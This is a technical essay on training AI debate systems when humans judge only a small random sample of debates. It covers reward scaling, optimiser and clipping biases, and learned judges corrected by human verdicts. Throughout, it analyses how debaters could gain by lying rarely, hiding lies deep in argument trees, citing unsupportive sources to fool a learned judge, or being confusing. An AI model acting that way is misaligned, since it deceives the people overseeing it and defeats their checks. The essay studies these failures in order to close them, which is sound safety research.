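Another check in the sketch is to freeze one debater, train its opponent further, and see whether the frozen debater's reward drops. If the developer uses the whole budget of 2,000 verdicts on this, half before the extra training and half after, the difference in average reward has a standard error of about 0.045, so a drop of less than about 0.09 could easily be chance. But a difference that small can reflect a lot of dishonesty. In the running example, arguing a debate dishonestly lowers a debater's reward by 0.6 on average, so a debater that lied in 15% of debates would average only 0.09 less than one that never lied.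 Halving the detectable difference would take four times as many verdicts.

No such test can detect rare lies. A debater that lies once in 1,000 debates loses only 0.0006 on average, so its strategy would count as an equilibrium under almost any approximation. Reading the transcripts is a better way to detect rare lies than comparing rewards. If judges could recognise every lie and found none in 2,000 randomly chosen debates, the developer could be 95% confident that the debater lies in less than 0.15% of all debates. An ordinary verdict is much weaker evidence, because it records only who won, and 40% of dishonest arguments win.

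According to the sketch, random errors in human judgment should "wash out over the course of training". The noise from the coin would also average out over enough debates, but that would not undo mistakes the system made in the meantime. This matters for the last two claims, because the sketch relies on continued training while the system is in use, with a debate about every answer and action. If humans judged only 2% of those debates and nothing else scored the rest, the system would take an average of 50 bad actions by the time a human judged one. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many bad actions it takes to do serious harm. The chance that a human judges at least one of them is 87% if it takes 100, but only 18% if it takes ten.

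## Do training algorithms pass the scaled reward on to the right statements?

On average, a plain policy gradient passes on the scaled reward exactly as it would if humans judged every debate. But developers rarely use a plain one. Their software also subtracts from, rescales and caps rewards, and most of these steps are suited to training in which every debate produces a reward. Some of the steps only change how fast a debater learns, but others change which strategy training favours, and running more debates does not correct that.

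### The plain policy gradient

Let g(t) be the direction of parameter change that makes the debater's statements in transcript t more likely. A plain policy gradient moves the network's parameters by the reward times g(t).

1. With scaled rewards, the update from one debate is (I·r/p)·g(t).
2. Once the transcript is complete, g(t) is fixed and the scaled reward averages v(t), so the average update is v(t)·g(t).
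3. Under full judging the update is r·g(t), which has the same average.

This holds at every point in training and for every parameter. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (2025) uses the same division for problems such as missing data and delayed rewards.

An extra step does not change the target of training if it multiplies the average effect of every reward term, in every debate, by the same positive number. The debater then learns in the same direction, only faster or slower.

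### Where to subtract the baseline

Most developers subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce noise. This doesn't change the average update. Making some outputs more likely makes others less likely, so g(t) averages zero over everything the debater might write, and so does g(t) times a constant baseline. The baseline can depend on the question, the side and the opponent, but not on the debater's own statements.

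With scaled rewards, the developer can subtract the baseline b in judged debates only or in all debates. Suppose a debater wins 95% of judged debates, so its average verdict is 0.9, and b is also 0.9.

| | Judged win | Judged loss | Unjudged | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged debates only: I·(r − b)/p | +5 | −95 | 0 | 9.5 |
| All debates: I·r/p − b | +49.1 | −50.9 | −0.9 | 49.2 |

Both versions have the right average, but the first removes about four fifths of the noise, while the second leaves nearly all of it because subtracting the same number from every reward cannot change their variance. The first version's reduction is smaller in closer contests. For a debater that wins 70% of judged debates, the variance falls from 49.84 to 42, and for one that wins 50%, the baseline is zero, so the variance does not change.

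The software must also divide the baseline by p, as well as the verdict. If it computes I·(r/p − b) instead, the average is v(t) − p(t)·b. This is harmless when every debate has the same judging probability. But if humans judge 10% of open, honest debates and 1% of bland, dishonest ones, a baseline of 0.9 subtracts an average of 0.09 from the honest debates and only 0.009 from the dishonest ones.

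### Clipping the reward

Software that clips rewards to between −10 and 10 cuts the stakes to a fifth, just as capping the debater's utility did. If verdicts are the only rewards and p is the same throughout, clipping affects only the speed of learning. If there is an unsampled reward term, clipping also changes what training optimizes for, because a bonus for dishonesty needs to exceed only 0.12, not 0.6.

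The developer can set the limit at 1/p or higher. If judging probabilities vary, the limit must be at least 1/p for the smallest p. Where that isn't possible, the developer can leave the verdict at ±1 and scale down the length penalty instead.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, has another kind of clipping. It takes several steps on the same batch and stops making an output more likely once its probability has risen by a set proportion, say 20%. It limits decreases in the same way. The limit has no effect at the first step, because the probabilities have not moved yet. Over later steps, an output whose verdict has a weight of 50 reaches the limit sooner than one with a weight of 1, and the extra weight then has no further effect. A small penalty on the unjudged debates may never move probabilities far enough to reach the limit. Taking a single step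 per batch avoids this problem, as does a learning rate low enough that few outputs reach the limit.

### Normalising within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does more damage. It has a model answer the same question several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the answer's advantage, replaces the reward in the update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls GRPO the workhorse of current training on problems that a program can check.

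Suppose a debater argues a question eight times, and humans judge one of the debates and declare it a win. If the win gets a reward of 50 and the unjudged debates get 0, the group has a mean of 6.25 and a standard deviation of 16.5. The judged debate gets an advantage of 43.75/16.5 = 2.65, and the other seven get −6.25/16.5 = −0.38. With a reward of 1 instead of 50, the mean and standard deviation would be fifty times smaller and the advantages would be the same. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that in any group of wins and losses, a win has an advantage of √(losses/wins), whatever the size of the reward. Here the seven unjudged debates count as losses, so the win's advantage is √7.

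The penalty of 0.38 on the unjudged debates is only noise, because they were selected by a coin flip regardless of their content and would have gained 0.38 if the judged debate had been a loss. The actual problem is that the factor 1/p disappears, and how much harm this does depends on where the software adds its other terms.

Many programs normalise the rewards and then separately apply the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Averaged over the coin flip, the verdict adds only about 0.05·v(t) to a debate's advantage instead of the intended v(t), so it has about a twentieth of its intended weight relative to the penalty.

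Adding the other terms before normalising is worse. Suppose short, dishonest arguments earn a bonus of 0.05, and a group of eight contains four honest and four dishonest debates. The chance that humans judge none of them is 0.98<sup>8</sup>, or 85%. In an unjudged group, the rewards are 0 and 0.05, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.025, so the honest debates get an advantage of −1 and the dishonest ones +1. A bonus of 0.0005 would produce the same advantages. Averaged over all groups, the bonus favours dishonesty by about 1.7, while the verdicts favour honesty by about 0.03. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes, in a group of two the division keeps only the sign of the difference in reward, so a debate just one word shorter than the other could receive the full advantage.

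If verdicts are the only rewards, the rewards in the 85% of groups without a verdict have a standard deviation of zero, so those groups have no effect on the model. Bay and Yearick call such groups silent. On 215,608 maths problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight answers would be silent because the answers were all right or all wrong. A method called DAPO discards silent groups, which saves computing time, but it would keep any group whose members differ in length penalty.

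One fix is to leave unjudged debates out of the group's statistics, but 87% of verdicts would then be alone in their group. A lone verdict equals its group's average, so its advantage is zero and the human's time is wasted. The developer can avoid this by waiting until all eight debates in a group are over, then choosing at random whether humans judge all of them or none. Humans would judge about 250 of the 12,500 groups, which still gives 2,000 verdicts, and every debate would still have a 2% chance of being judged. However, the verdicts would be less varied, covering 250 questions instead of about 1,900.

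Even in a fully judged group, dividing by the standard deviation changes the training target because it gives more weight to questions where nearly all the verdicts agree. With large groups and a win rate of q, the method maximises the average of 2·arcsin(√q) instead of the average of q. Subtracting the group's average leaves the target unchanged. Bay and Yearick show that this equals subtracting the average of the other outputs, apart from a constant factor, so it is an ordinary baseline.

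A habit that raised the win rate from 50% to 52% on evenly balanced questions and lowered it from 95% to 94% on easy ones would improve the average win rate if the two kinds were equally common. On the arcsine scale, though, it gains 0.040 and loses 0.044, so training would discourage it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a difficulty bias and propose dropping the division. Their version, Dr. GRPO, trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on a set of competition maths problems, a record for that size at the time, so dropping the division need not reduce performance much.

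One argument for keeping GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation is that, in a simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO improved on the hardest problems while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled on them. But a developer who wants more effort on hard questions can set each question's weight explicitly, so that it doesn't depend on which answers happen to be sampled. Experiments confirm that the division can change the final result of training. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculated that, with a bonus for diverse answers, the division would shift the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and trained models with nine billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the calculation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that the division also makes models overconfident when outcomes are partly random, as human verdicts are. Without it, the estimated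 advantage stays proportional to the true one.

Some developers normalise over the whole batch instead, as *REINFORCE++* (2025) recommends. This gives every question the same weight and preserves the balance between reward terms that were summed before normalisation. However, it still cancels part of the factor 1/p, which weakens the verdicts relative to any penalty applied outside the normalisation. At p = 0.02, the scaled rewards have a standard deviation of about 7, so the verdicts keep about a seventh of their intended weight. The developer can restore the intended weight by computing the standard deviation from the judged verdicts alone and dividing by p afterwards.

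### Adam

Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) is the most common optimiser, a program that turns gradients into parameter changes, for training language models. It keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient and one of the squared gradient, and moves the parameter by the first divided by the square root of the second. Multiplying all gradients by 50 multiplies both parts of this fraction by 50, so dividing verdicts by p makes no difference if they are the only rewards.

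Adam can change the value that training converges to when rare, large gradients oppose frequent, small ones. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) constructs a problem with one parameter between −1 and 1. Every third gradient has size C and pushes the parameter towards −1, the best value. The other two have size 1 and push it towards +1. Because C is more than 2, the large gradient outweighs the two small ones combined, and plain gradient descent finds the best value. In Adam, each large gradient raises the running average of squared gradients, which shrinks the step it produces. The average then falls before the small gradients arrive, so their steps are relatively larger. If the average forgets old gradients quickly enough, Adam ends up at +1, the worst value.

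Scaled verdicts and a reward term applied in every debate can produce the same pattern. Suppose each update uses one debate and humans judge exactly every fiftieth. The verdict, scaled up by 50, pushes a single parameter towards honesty by 0.6 × 50 = 30, and a bonus for dishonesty pushes it the other way by 0.5 in every debate. Over fifty updates, plain gradient descent moves the parameter 30 − 25 = 5 units towards honesty, as full judging would.

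Adam's result depends on β₂, which sets how many updates its average of squared gradients effectively covers. At 0.999 the average covers roughly 1,000 updates, and the parameter moves towards honesty by 1.1 times the learning rate. At 0.95 it covers only about 20 updates, less than half the time between verdicts, and the parameter moves towards dishonesty by 1.6 times the learning rate. The lower value is common. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of GPT-3, Llama and DeepSeek all used it. They also set β₁, which controls the average of the gradients themselves, to 0.9, the value assumed in these figures.

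Zhang and colleagues defend Adam by pointing out that Reddi and colleagues chose the problem after fixing the settings, while developers choose the settings for a problem they already have. They prove that, for a fixed problem, Adam comes close to a solution if β₂ is large enough, and they advise raising β₂ as batches get smaller. However, *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) constructs failures for every choice of settings using gradients that differ in size by at most a factor of three, so Adam can fail even when the sizes differ by far less than a factor of fifty.

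The danger is greatest with small batches. With batches of 64, a memory of 20 updates already covers about 26 verdicts, so the average of squares stays fairly steady. A developer who uses an unsampled reward term should raise β₂ or the batch size until the memory covers many verdicts. Another fix is AMSGrad, from Reddi and colleagues, which divides by the largest average of squares so far, so a period without verdicts cannot enlarge the steps.

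### Clipping the gradient

Many programs also limit the length of the whole gradient before the optimiser uses it, to stop one unusual batch from disrupting the model. In the same one-parameter example, a limit of 10 would reduce the push from each verdict to 10 and leave the small pushes unchanged. Over fifty updates, the parameter would move 14.5 units towards dishonesty instead of 5 towards honesty.

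*Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich, 2023) explains when clipping makes training settle in the wrong place. Without noise, clipping shortens the early steps but affects only the speed of training, because gradients shrink near a solution and fall below the limit. With noise, single gradients can exceed the limit even at the solution. If they are larger on one side than on the other, clipping removes more from that side and shifts where training settles. Noise that is the same on both sides doesn't cause this shift. Rare verdicts set against a steady penalty produce very lopsided noise, because nearly all the large gradients come from the verdicts.

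The worst remaining error is proportional to σ²/c if c is larger than σ, where σ² is the variance of the gradient and c is the clipping limit. At p = 0.02, the variance is about fifty times what it is when every debate is judged, so the limit has to be about fifty times higher to give the same guarantee. Larger batches also help, because a batch with 64 verdicts rarely produces an extreme gradient. A developer worried about sudden jumps can lower the learning rate instead, which shrinks the effects of verdicts and penalties alike. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) also concludes that clipping the whole gradient removes signal as well as noise.

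### One verdict for a whole transcript

The human gives one verdict on a debate that may run to thousands of tokens. The simplest method gives every token the debater wrote the same reward. This is correct on average because a statement that makes winning more likely appears more often in winning transcripts, while one that makes no difference gains as often as it loses. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes the method as simple and robust but slow to pass credit back to important early steps.

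In a single training run, gains and losses may not cancel. Suppose a debater opens half its debates with "Let us be clear", and the phrase has no effect on judges. With 100,000 verdicts, the average reward for debates with and without the phrase would typically differ by about 0.006 by chance. With 2,000 verdicts, the difference would be about 0.04. Among 1,000 such harmless features, about 50 would then seem to raise or lower the reward by more than 0.08, and training would start to encourage or suppress them. A skill that raises the average reward by only 0.03 would be hard to distinguish from these chance differences.

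When a debater picks up a habit by accident, later verdicts don't reverse it, because judges are indifferent to it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model can be useful here because it applies whether or not a debate is judged, and it pulls the model back from such habits. Smaller training steps also help, because they limit how much the model adopts the mannerisms of any single judged transcript.

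Many programs also divide each output's reward by its number of tokens, which changes the target. Liu and colleagues found this division in GRPO and in several popular versions of PPO. A judged loss of 50 is a penalty of 0.2 per token when spread over 250 tokens, but only 0.05 over 1,000. Wins instead favour short outputs. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the effect of losses in training, where models that learned from wrong answers as well as right ones produced longer outputs. A losing debater would learn to write at length, which would also lower its chance of being judged if judges abandon long debates. Dividing by the same constant for every debate removes this length bias.

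A developer can give turns different amounts of credit by training a value model, which uses the debate so far to predict the average verdict. Suppose it predicts 0 before and after a debater's first turn, 0.6 after the second and 0.4 after the third, and the debater wins after the fourth. The developer can use these numbers in two ways.

- Credit each turn with the change in the prediction. The four turns get 0, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.6, which add up to the verdict of 1. This pinpoints the second turn, but an error in the value model becomes an error in the target.
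- Credit each turn with the verdict minus the prediction just before it. The turns get 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.6. This is noisier, but the prediction is only a baseline, so the average update is right however poor the value model is.

In both cases the software multiplies the credits by 1/p and ignores unjudged debates. Newer methods refine the first approach. *VETTA* (2026) trains one value model to score both whole turns and single tokens, and reports better results on tasks with many turns.

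Other methods add a separate reward for each turn, as *TRACE* (2026) does for long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which a language model scores every turn. In a debate, these rewards would be unsampled reward terms. A bonus of 0.02 for each turn with a citation adds up to 0.6 over thirty turns, which equals the whole advantage of honesty in the running example. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) avoided an outside measure of quality by rewarding each speech with the judge's expected confidence at the end of the debate. They estimated this by playing out the remaining speeches. Their judge was a language model, whereas human judges would have to give a verdict on each continuation.

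### Verdicts that arrive late

A human judge may return a verdict hours or days after the debate. If the software updates the model every five minutes, a verdict that takes a day arrives 288 updates late, and by then the debater argues differently.

Using late verdicts as if they were fresh can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a debater faces a weak opponent and receives an average verdict of 0.9 when it argues honestly and 0.5 when it argues dishonestly. It was honest in half of its debates when it wrote the transcripts, and it is now honest in 90%. Dishonest transcripts are therefore five times as common in the data as in its current debates, and because they mostly won, the software reinforces them. If one parameter sets how often the debater is honest, the average update to that parameter is −0.18, towards dishonesty, when it should be +0.036.

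The standard correction multiplies each reward by the current model's probability of producing the transcript, divided by the old model's probability of producing it. Here, honest transcripts are weighted by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and dishonest ones by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which gives exactly +0.036. A baseline of 0.7 would also restore the right direction in this case, but not the right size.

These ratios can become very large for long transcripts. If the new model makes each of 5,000 tokens just 0.1% more likely, the ratio for the whole transcript is about 148, and the software then multiplies it by 50 because verdicts are rare. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) warns that such ratios add noise to the gradient, and it scales down a group of outputs when the group's average ratio passes a limit. This reintroduces the bias that clipping causes, but the bias shrinks as the groups get larger.

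Language-model developers already face a mild form of the problem. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes asynchronous training, in which a model keeps producing outputs while the software updates it, as the standard way to train at scale. It shows that the delay also makes the value model inaccurate, because it keeps predicting results for the old debater. *COPC* (2026) adds that correcting the weight of each token is not enough if the token's credit still depends on how the old model continued. For example, an opening statement may have lost only because the old debater defended it badly. *BRACE* remains stable with data 50 updates old and *COPC* with data 64 updates old, well short of the 288 in the example. In self-play, a late verdict also reflects how an argument fared against an old opponent, and reweighting the debater's own statements does not correct for that.

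Discarding the oldest verdicts is risky. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time a model spends producing an output from the time the output waits afterwards, and points out that rejecting the oldest outputs may mostly reject the harder problems. Human judges probably take longest over confusing debates, so a deadline would reward debaters for being confusing, as also happens when judges give up.

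The cleanest solution is to pause updates until all the verdicts on a batch are in. With 31 batches of 3,200 debates and one day to judge each batch, the run would take at least a month, and expensive hardware would sit idle for much of that time unless the developer had other work for it.

### Debates that split into sub-debates

Some forms of debate examine only part of an argument, and that selection may need a weight too. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes such rules, which OpenAI researchers developed for debates between people. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims and object to each other's claims. A debater may concede an objection or challenge it. The next round is about one of the challenged objections, and this continues until no challenges remain or the debate reaches a depth limit. The judge then decides the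 last round, mostly ignoring the earlier ones, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.

These rules need no weights apart from 1/p. Even if humans judged every debate, each debate would follow a single path and get a single verdict, so the choice of path is part of the game and the payoff already accounts for it. The choice also isn't random, so there is no selection probability to divide by. Barnes and colleagues did not settle who should choose the path, and to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose. If the honest debater wins under that rule, they win even on the least favourable path.

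The calculation changes if the developer wants debaters to be accountable for every claim in the tree. Suppose each claim rests on three others, down to four levels, and the reward under full judging is the sum of the verdicts on all of them. There are 3 claims at the first level, then 9, 27 and 81. To save time, the software follows one random path and a human judges the four claims on it. A claim at the fourth level has a 1 in 81 chance of being on the path, so its verdict needs a weight of 81. Verdicts at the third, second and first levels need weights of 27, 9 and 3.

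Without these weights, a debater does best to put its lies at the deepest level. A lie with a penalty of 1 when a judge sees it has an expected penalty of 0.33 at the first level and 0.012 at the fourth. With the weights, the expected penalty is 1 at every level. But if humans also judge only 2% of debates, a verdict at the fourth level has a weight of 81 × 50 = 4,050, and if a debater lies at that level in every one of 100,000 debates, humans see the lie about 25 times. If the reward is the average verdict on the 81 fourth-level claims instead of their sum, the factors of 81 cancel and each verdict counts once, but the penalty for a single lie is then only 1/81 of what it would be with the sum.

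An opponent who can find the lie can steer the debate to it every time, which makes random paths with large weights unnecessary. These paths are useful mainly when nobody knows where the error is, as in an obfuscated argument.

### Which steps bias the incentive?

Most of the harmful steps don't affect the target as long as the verdict is the only reward and every debate is equally likely to be judged. Even then, dividing by group standard deviations or by length can do harm, as can using late verdicts without correction.

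| Step | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the baseline in all debates | Noise | Subtract it in judged debates only, and divide it by p |
| Clipping rewards | Bias if there are other reward terms or p varies | Set the limit at 1/p or higher |
| Normalising within groups | Bias | Judge whole groups and do not divide by the standard deviation |
| Adam | Bias if there are other reward terms and few verdicts within its memory | Longer memory, larger batches or AMSGrad |
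| Clipping gradients | Bias when large gradients come mostly from one side | Higher limit or larger batches |
| Equal credit for every token | Noise | Baseline for each turn |
| Dividing by length | Bias | Divide by a constant |
| Late verdicts | Bias, or noise after correction | Wait for the whole batch |
| Scoring randomly chosen sub-claims | Bias without weights, noise with them | Let the final round decide the debate |

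A developer can look for bias without using human judges by having a program judge a large set of debates. The developer trains one copy of the model on all the verdicts and many other copies on random 2% samples with scaled rewards, then compares how the copies change over a short stretch of training. The copies trained on samples will differ a lot from one another because of noise. But if their average change is in a different direction from the change under full judging, some step in the software is altering the incentive.

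## Can a learned judge fill in the missing verdicts without changing the incentives?

A learned judge can fill in the missing verdicts without changing the incentives if human verdicts correct its scores, with each correction weighted by 1/p. The judge is a model that predicts human verdicts. It can score all 100,000 debates in the running example, so debaters also learn from the 98,000 that no human judges. The danger is that they learn to convince the model instead of people.

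### Three ways to use the scores

Let f be the learned judge's score for a transcript and h the human verdict, which earlier formulas called r. As before, v is the average human verdict on that transcript. The developer can use f alone as the reward, replace f with h whenever a human judges the debate, or use the corrected reward f + (I/p)·(h − f).

| Reward | Judged debate | Unjudged debate | Average for a transcript |
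|---|---|---|---|
| Learned judge alone | f | f | f |
| Mixture | h | f | p·v + (1 − p)·f |
| Corrected reward | f + (h − f)/p | f | v |

Suppose a debater discovers that citing sources that don't support its claims raises its average score from the learned judge by 0.6. This tactic lowers the average human verdict by 0.4, because people check some of the sources.

If the learned judge's score is the whole reward, the tactic gains 0.6. The mixture uses every available human verdict, but at p = 0.02 it still rewards the tactic with 0.98 × 0.6 − 0.02 × 0.4 = +0.58. The mixture discourages the tactic only if humans judge more than 60% of debates. Dividing the human verdicts in the mixture by p still leaves the tactic with a gain of 0.98 × 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.19, because nothing cancels the learned judge's reward in unjudged debates.

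The corrected reward removes that gain. The average change is 0.6 + (−0.4 − 0.6) = −0.4, the same as under full judging. If the learned judge gives a debate +1 and a human would give it −1, the reward is 1 + 50 × (−2) = −99 when a human judges the debate and +1 when no human does. The average reward is therefore 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−99) = −1, which is the human verdict.

The general proof is short.

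1. Once the transcript is complete, f is a fixed number. The coin is independent of the verdict, so I·(h − f) has an average of p·(v − f).
2. Dividing by p gives v − f.
3. Adding f gives v.

The score f cancels out of the average, so every strategy has the same expected reward as under full judging, even if the learned judge is badly biased or produces random numbers. The best responses and equilibria are therefore the same too. If the other debater receives the negative of this reward, the game also remains zero-sum.

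### The score must come before the verdict

The proof fails if the human verdict on a debate can influence the learned judge's score for that debate. This could easily happen by accident, for example if the software trains the learned judge on a batch of verdicts before calculating the debaters' rewards for those debates. If the judge has memorised the new verdicts, h − f is zero in every judged debate and the correction disappears. The debater then receives h in judged debates and f in the others, which is the mixture, and the tactic earns +0.58 again.

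Partial memorisation is also harmful. If training closes 41% of the gap between f and h in the judged debates and leaves the other scores unchanged, the average penalty for the tactic falls from 0.4 to zero.

The developer can prevent this by recording the learned judge's scores before anyone sees the verdicts, and training the judge on those verdicts only after calculating the rewards. Rescoring an old batch with a newer judge would bring the problem back. The developer can instead use cross-fitting, which means splitting the verdicts into two halves, training a separate judge on each half, and using each judge to score only the debates in the other half.

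### How much noise remains

Write d for the error h − f. The variance then follows in four steps.

1. The corrected reward is f + I·d/p. Since I² = I, its square is f² + 2·I·f·d/p + I·d²/p².
2. Averaging over the coin gives E[f²] + 2·E[f·d] + E[d²]/p.
3. Since h = f + d, the average of h² is E[f²] + 2·E[f·d] + E[d²]. The average in step 2 is therefore E[h²] + (1/p − 1)·E[d²].
4. The corrected reward and the verdict have the same mean. Subtracting its square gives a variance of Var(h) + (1/p − 1)·E[(h − f)²].

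Only the last term depends on the learned judge. If verdicts and scores are each +1 or −1, the squared error is 4 when they disagree and 0 when they agree, so its average is four times the rate of disagreement. The table gives the variance for honest argument at p = 0.02, and the numbers of debates and verdicts needed to measure the gap between honest and dishonest argument with a standard error of 0.1.

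| Learned judge | Variance | Debates per strategy | Verdicts per strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.84 | 9,980 | 200 |
| 75% agreement | 49.84 | 9,980 | 200 |
| 90% agreement | 20.4 | 4,100 | 82 |
| 98% agreement | 4.8 | 964 | 19 |

With a good learned judge, 19 human verdicts per strategy are enough, compared with 180 under full judging. Random sampling can therefore save most of the human judgments, but only when combined with a learned judge. The 19 verdicts don't include those needed to train the learned judge, although the same verdict can correct a reward and then serve as training data.

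At 75% agreement, a learned judge given full weight is useless, because its errors are on average as large as the verdicts it is trying to predict. A judge that agreed with humans half the time would double the noise. The developer can fix this by giving a weak judge less weight. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a procedure for this called power tuning. Here, it means replacing f with λ·f in both places where it appears in the corrected reward, which leaves the average at v. For scores of ±1, the best λ is twice the rate of agreement minus one. At 75% agreement λ is 0.5, which lowers the variance from 49.84 to 37.6. At 50% it is zero, so the developer should ignore the judge. The developer has to choose λ from earlier batches, for the same reason that the score must come before the verdict.

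Running more debates without human verdicts helps only up to a point. With 2,000 verdicts and 90% agreement, the standard error of the average reward cannot fall below √(0.4/2,000) = 0.0141, however many debates the learned judge scores. With 100,000 debates it is already 0.0143. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for training. Every method in the unbiased family it covers has a minimum variance that depends on the number of human labels, unless the gradients from human and AI labels vary in perfect proportion.

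### The correction and the training software

Training software can distort corrected rewards more easily than scaled rewards. With a learned judge, f affects the debater's training in every debate but human corrections are rare, so clipping and a short averaging window in Adam can change what the debater is trained to maximize, even without a length penalty or other extra reward.

If the software clips rewards to between −10 and 10, the debate that the learned judge scores +1 and humans score −1 earns an average reward of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−10) = +0.78 instead of −1. The debater would learn to fool the judge even though the developer wrote the correct formula. The limit must be at least 2/p − 1 = 99, whereas 50 was enough without the learned judge, because a correction can be twice as large as a scaled verdict.

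Dividing by a group's standard deviation also causes a problem. Frankel and colleagues combine human and AI rewards in GRPO and show that the two must be normalised separately. Normalising the combined reward gives a different update, because its standard deviation depends on both parts. Their trusted source scores either all eight answers to a question or none of them. Having humans judge either all the debates in a group or none of them would meet the same requirement.

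### When debaters find the judge's weaknesses

The average squared error E[(h − f)²] depends on the debates the current debaters produce, so it changes as they learn. A learned judge that agrees with humans on 98% of today's debates may do much worse on next month's.

Under the corrected reward, debaters gain nothing on average by exploiting the learned judge, but they can still drift into doing so. A debater that tries a new tactic the learned judge overrates gets the higher score every time until a human judges one of those debates. The chance that no human judges any of the first 34 is about 50%. Debaters may also move away from familiar arguments simply because they are getting better at debating.

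Suppose the learned judge agrees with humans on 98% of ordinary debates but only 40% of those that contain the misleading citations. If 10% of debates contain them, the variance rises from 4.8 to about 16. At 30% it is about 39, and above 40% the developer would have less noise without the learned judge. The developer can look for signs of this by checking the learned judge against the human verdicts. A batch of 3,200 debates includes about 64 human verdicts, and the learned judge should get one or two of them wrong if all the debates are ordinary, but about five if 10% contain the tactic.

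Retraining the judge on fresh verdicts brings the error down again. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games using only the scores of a reward predictor. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which they preferred, and the predictor learned from their choices while the agent trained. They saw less than 1% of what the agents did. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on the Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

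In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead of throughout training. The agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that human feedback has to continue during training.

Their agents' reward was f alone, so only retraining protected against the predictor's mistakes. If debaters were trained this way, the misleading citations would gain them 0.6 until retraining corrected the learned judge. Under the corrected reward, the citations lose them 0.4 on average from the start, and retraining is needed only to reduce the noise.

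Retraining may be slow, however. If 10% of debates contain the tactic, a batch of 64 verdicts includes only about six examples, and the learned judge may need several batches to recognise it. By then the debaters may have found another weakness. People in the 2017 experiments answered each comparison in three to five seconds, so they could supply hundreds an hour, while a human judge who spends fifteen minutes on each debate can supply only four verdicts.

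### How many debates should humans judge?

A lower judging probability makes each debate cheaper but noisier. To reach a given precision, the developer needs a number of debates proportional to the variance, so the total cost is proportional to the variance multiplied by the cost per debate. Let V be Var(h), E the average squared error, c<sub>d</sub> the cost of running a debate and c<sub>h</sub> the cost of a human verdict. The quantity to minimise is

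(V − E + E/p)·(c<sub>d</sub> + p·c<sub>h</sub>).

Only two of the terms in this product vary with p when it is multiplied out: (V − E)·c<sub>h</sub>·p, which grows with p, and E·c<sub>d</sub>/p, which shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives (V − E)·c<sub>h</sub> = E·c<sub>d</sub>/p², and therefore

p* = √(E·c<sub>d</sub> / ((V − E)·c<sub>h</sub>)).

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derived this formula for combining a cheap, inaccurate rater with an expensive, accurate one to estimate how well an AI system performs. The table below gives the best rates for honest argument in the running example if a debate costs $0.10 and a verdict $20. The last column gives the cost of measuring honest argument's average reward with a standard error of 0.1.

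| Learned judge | Best judging rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $1,688 |
| 90% agreement | 6.7% | $923 |
| 98% agreement | 2.3% | $237 |

Without a learned judge, f is zero or a constant baseline, and E is at least as large as V. Raising p then always lowers the total cost, so the developer should have humans judge every debate. The same is true when a learned judge has low agreement with humans. At these prices, judging only a sample becomes cheaper once agreement passes about 79%, or a somewhat lower threshold if the developer shrinks a weak judge's scores.

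The cost changes slowly near the best rate. At 90% agreement, judging 2% of debates instead of 6.7% raises the cost from $923 to $1,022. The prices matter more than the exact rate. If running a debate costs $0.50 and a verdict costs $15, as in the earlier comparison of training costs, the best rates rise to 17% for 90% agreement and 5.9% for 98%.

The formula leaves out two reasons for more human judging. It doesn't count the fresh verdicts that the learned judge needs, and it considers only how precisely the developer can estimate an average. At 99.9% agreement, it gives a human judging rate of 0.5%. If the debater told a lie once in 1,000 debates, the chance that a human would judge at least one debate containing it in a run of 100,000 would then be only 39%.

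Angelopoulos and colleagues also tested their methods on real data. They estimated how often people would prefer one chatbot's answers to another's, using a small model as the cheap rater. The expensive rater, standing in for a person, was the majority of ten ratings from a larger model. To reach an error of 0.05, they needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have required. In that test, they selected which answers to send to the expensive rater using settings taken from comparisons of other chatbots. The gains were smaller when they estimated the settings from the first 200 examples instead.

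### Judging uncertain debates more often

The learned judge may be almost certain about some debates and undecided about others. Human verdicts are more useful in the undecided debates, so a developer can set a higher judging probability p(t) for them and divide each correction by p(t). The average reward is still v, so debaters gain nothing by making their debates look clear-cut.

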